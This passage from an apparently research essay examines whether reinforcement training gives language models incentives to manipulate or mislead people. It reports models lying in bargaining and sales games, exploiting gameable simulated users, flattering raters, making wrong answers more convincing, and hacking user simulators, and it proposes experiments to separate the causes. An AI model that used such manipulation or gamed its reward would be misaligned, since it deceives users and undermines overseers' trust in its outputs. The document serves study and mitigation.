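In that experiment, the model's outputs changed its later reward, but this doesn't mean the model had an incentive to change it. Ordinary training maximises the current score and doesn't reward the model for raising its score in the next round. That incentive requires something that selects for success across rounds. Developers can create it by repeatedly retraining a model, comparing versions on users' approval and keeping the winner. Carroll and colleagues note that this outer loop might push recommender systems towards long-term manipulation even without reinforcement learning.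 OpenAI based its decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o update partly on live users' thumbs up, so the model's effect on users could influence whether it was released, whatever supplied the training reward.

### Persuasion on instruction

In many of the persuasion experiments, the model tried to influence people because it was instructed to. Shen and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it had a "hidden incentive" and must secretly guide the user towards it. In the language of influence diagrams, this is an instruction rather than an incentive, because no reward depends on whether the user gives in. The same is true for Claude in the paid quiz and for the chatbots with covert goals.

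These experiments measure how strongly a model's output affects people's beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues call the effect on people "efficacy" and separate it from "propensity", or how readily a model uses manipulative tactics. Neither is an incentive, because a model with high efficacy may never be rewarded for persuading people, and its propensity may just reflect how it follows instructions.

The prediction still requires efficacy, because training cannot exploit a causal link that has zero strength. To calculate the reward for changing a belief, researchers also need to know how that change affects the rating. The experiments on conspiracy theories and on flattery in personal disputes measured both beliefs and ratings, so they are more informative about incentives than studies that measured belief alone.

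Describing an incentive in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it either. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios. They varied the stated incentive, how much manipulation would help, and the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it.

In one game, two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to the value each claimed to place on them, and the incentive was a penalty for overstating that value. The largest penalty made lying a losing move. Changing the penalty affected lying about twice as much as changing the instructions. In another game, about contributing to a village's common pool, the incentive was only a verbal restatement, and the instructions mattered three times as much as the incentive.

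Llama, the only non-reasoning model of the six, barely responded to the bargaining penalty, while the other five responded at least seven times as strongly. An agent that maximised its payoff would have stopped lying once lying became unprofitable, so researchers can't assume that a model will maximise a payoff just because the prompt describes one.

### Simulated users as a test of the training method

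Williams and colleagues wrote the rating instructions for their simulated users, so they knew which replies would earn high ratings. This makes their experiments a good test of whether training finds those replies, but not of how many real people would reward harmful replies.

Their settings also differ in how well they match the theory. The therapy chatbot can earn high ratings without changing the user, but in the action-advice setting the reward depends on persuading the user to try something risky. The action-advice setting is the closest match to the diagram, though Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic.

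They expected manipulation to emerge whatever the training method, since its root cause is imperfect feedback. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested a different method, GRPO, on 11 models in three of the same settings, with half the users gameable. GRPO has the model write several replies to the same message (five in this case) and makes the better-rated ones more likely.

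In therapy, larger models exploited gameable users less (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84), but in action advice and politics they exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72). Two medium-sized models without safety training behaved about as badly in therapy as the smallest chat models, so the larger models' lower harm there apparently came from safety training rather than size alone.

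KTO and GRPO differ in how likely they are to pick up rare replies. KTO, as Williams and colleagues used it, selects the ten best-rated conversations out of every 160, while GRPO compares replies in groups of five. If a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, about 80% of pools of 160 will contain at least one, and a high rating can put it among the ten selected. Only about 5% of groups of five will contain one. GRPO therefore mostly reinforces what the model already does fairly often, and safety training has made harmful replies rare.

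A model could also earn high ratings from the simulated users safely. In therapy and action advice, for instance, replies that asked the user a question tended to score better. This is consistent with the diagram, because a model can influence someone's satisfaction without harming them.

Simulated users also have weaknesses. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent learns phrasing that draws extra hints or favourable responses from one simulator. The agent's training reward rises, but the agent does not improve in general. One check is to replace the simulator with a different language model and see whether the gain remains.

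Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. As Zhou and colleagues conclude, success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator. Testing the agent with a second simulator helps, but the two language models may share habits that people lack.

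### Tasks with no honest way to succeed

A model that can't solve its task may learn to mislead because nothing else raises its reward. Shortening the stories had this effect in the disputed reading experiment. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the model would have exploited its reward nearly as much if being truthful could have raised that reward substantially.

Even when the task is solvable, convincing errors are still rewarded, because the model will still get some questions wrong, but training can also make its answers more accurate. When the task is impossible, training can only make wrong answers more convincing. If misleading increases only in that case, the result can't show whether the same training would favour misleading answers when correct ones were within reach.

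In the sales task used by Zaman and colleagues, a model answered a buyer's factual questions about a product that was good, mixed or defective. Product quality affected the model's rate of false and misleading answers more than three times as much as the instructions or the stated incentive did. But an honest seller of a defective product loses the sale, so changing the product changed both the gain from lying and the chance of succeeding honestly, and the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

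### When training finds nothing

Longer conversations should give a system more opportunities for influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system can't make someone addicted in one step, but might over many. But Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm when they tried runs of up to ten steps.

This looks like evidence against the prediction, but the training was unstable, and they concluded that their method wasn't a good enough optimiser for conversations of that length. Suppose we start out 50% confident that longer conversations reward additional manipulation. If they do, and the method would discover it only 20% of the time, finding nothing should lower our confidence to about 44%:

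$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.44.$$

Suppose we are 50% confident that an exploit exists, and training would find it 90% of the time if it did. If training finds nothing, our confidence should fall to about 9%. Experimenters can estimate this detection rate by planting an exploit that is known to increase reward and checking how often training finds it.

Results also depend on how long training runs. In the therapy runs by Eshuijs and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model showed no extra exploitation of gameable users during the first half of training, then became worse than the two smaller models in its family. Stopping halfway would have made the model look safe.

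### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four properties that definitions of manipulation use in different combinations. The experiments observe some of them much better than others.

| Property | Question | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the person raise the system's reward? | Set by the experimenters in simulations; partly measured in people, as in the higher ratings for flattery |
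| Intent | Does the system act through reasoning or planning about its influence? | The therapy chatbot's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it chose its reply |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to influence them? | Hidden goals and concealed booking errors; occasionally, whether people sensed that something was wrong |
| Harm | Is the person worse off than they would otherwise have been? | Bad purchases, wrong verdicts and less willingness to repair a conflict |

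*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intent from incentive. Intent concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling a variable. Both require the same kind of path through the causal graph, so we can't distinguish them from the graph alone.

A better test of intent is to change which behaviour is rewarded and see whether the system adapts. For example, an experimenter could tell the therapy chatbot that a particular gullible user dislikes encouragement. If the chatbot stopped encouraging that user, its behaviour would seem to depend on the approval it expected. If it continued, it would more likely have learned a fixed response to the word "gullible".

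The other two properties are also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system tried to influence them may prompt them to say yes. Harm has to be judged against a baseline, and the right baseline is often debatable. Someone whose opinion changes during a conversation might have changed it anyway, or might now be better informed. Misleading answers to factual questions avoid much of this difficulty, so they are well suited to testing incentives.

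### Cutting the path on purpose

The most direct way to test whether an incentive causes a behaviour is to remove only that incentive. The path-specific objectives proposed by Farquhar and colleagues offer a way to do this. Their example is an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river.

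An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. The path-specific agent's reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Under that calculation the short route earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river by accident, the calculation can include this, and the agent will take the short route. The agent still responds to the person's position but gains nothing by changing it.

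Removing a system's incentive to influence people doesn't remove all of its influence. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a news feed whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' interests without making the recommendations much less accurate. But their interests still changed, and changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Researchers who remove the incentive should therefore expect less influence, and treat what remains as a side effect.

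With ratings, the experimenter can't simply hold the rater's belief fixed, but in the reading task the experimenter can replace the model's argument, because each output consists of a choice between two options and an argument for that choice. The rater could judge the model's choice alongside an argument for the same option that the model wrote before training. The model could then earn more reward by choosing better, but its own argument wouldn't affect the reward. The method also suits this task because the model gives only one answer, and, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects over several steps without further assumptions.

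### A test with three factors

A sharper experiment would vary three things independently:

- How easily raters are swayed. All of them see the full passage for three minutes, but a randomly chosen half also have a tool that checks quotations.
- Whether the task is solvable. The model receives either the whole passage or only its opening.
- Where the reward comes from. It comes from live raters reading the model's own argument, from a frozen reward model trained on such raters' earlier verdicts, or from live raters reading the replacement argument.

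This makes twelve versions of the training. After training, new raters without the tool would judge the model's answers from before and after, on questions it got wrong both times. The outcome would be the change in the raters' false positive rate.

| Main cause of misleading answers | Easily swayed raters, compared with others | Solvable task | Frozen reward model, compared with live raters | Replacement arguments |
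|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to influence live raters | Larger rise | Smaller rise, but still some | Smaller rise | Little or no rise |
| No honest way to succeed | Larger rise, but only if the task is unsolvable | Little or no rise | Similar rise | Little or no rise |
| Flaws peculiar to the reward model | Little difference | Some rise if the flaws remain | Larger rise | Little or no rise |
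| Side effects of training | Little difference | Some rise | Similar rise | Similar rise |

These causes can operate together, so the size of each difference matters as much as its direction. Side effects are a serious possibility, since OpenAI's mathematics model became harder for people to check after training for correctness alone. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded only the right choice as a control, the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed proxies, which is some evidence against this explanation.

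The test would take live raters hundreds of hours. The short GRPO runs by Eshuijs and colleagues used 600 messages with five replies each, or 3,000 replies. At three minutes per reply, one such run would take 150 hours of rating, as much as the entire human study by Wen and colleagues. The four versions that use live raters and the model's own arguments would take 600 hours.

The replacement arguments would take less rater time, because raters could judge both options for each question in advance. This would take each group 60 hours, and the same verdicts would work for both the solvable and the unsolvable task. Training the reward models and running the final test would add to that.

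These runs might also be too short to show an effect. A thirteenth version could use an automatic rater that approves any answer containing a quotation. If the model didn't learn to add quotations, a null result in the other twelve would mean little.

One task wouldn't be enough either. Zaman and colleagues found almost no relation between how manipulative a model was on one task and on another (average rank correlation 0.055). They thought difficulty mattered most when a model could misstate facts, while instructions and incentives mattered most when it could misrepresent what it would do. They wrote down their prediction for a sixth task before running it, and all six models behaved as predicted. But the overall difference between the two kinds of task wasn't statistically significant once they accounted for having only six tasks ($p = 0.106$).

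### Using the results without settling the theory

A false answer misleads the person who accepts it, whether the cause was an incentive, a spillover or an accident of training. Developers can therefore act on much of this evidence without waiting for a better test of the theory. For example, if people accept more wrong answers from a new version of a model, developers have a reason to hold that version back.

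Developers can also use the simulations to check whether a small group of users is receiving harmful advice, and whether filtering has prevented it, without knowing how common gameable users are.

How a developer should fix the problem depends on its cause. If live ratings reward new ways of influencing people, a frozen reward model would help. If the reward model has learned to favour confident errors, the developer needs better ratings, for example from people who can check the quotations. If the model is making up answers because it never received the relevant part of a document, the developer should fix the input first.
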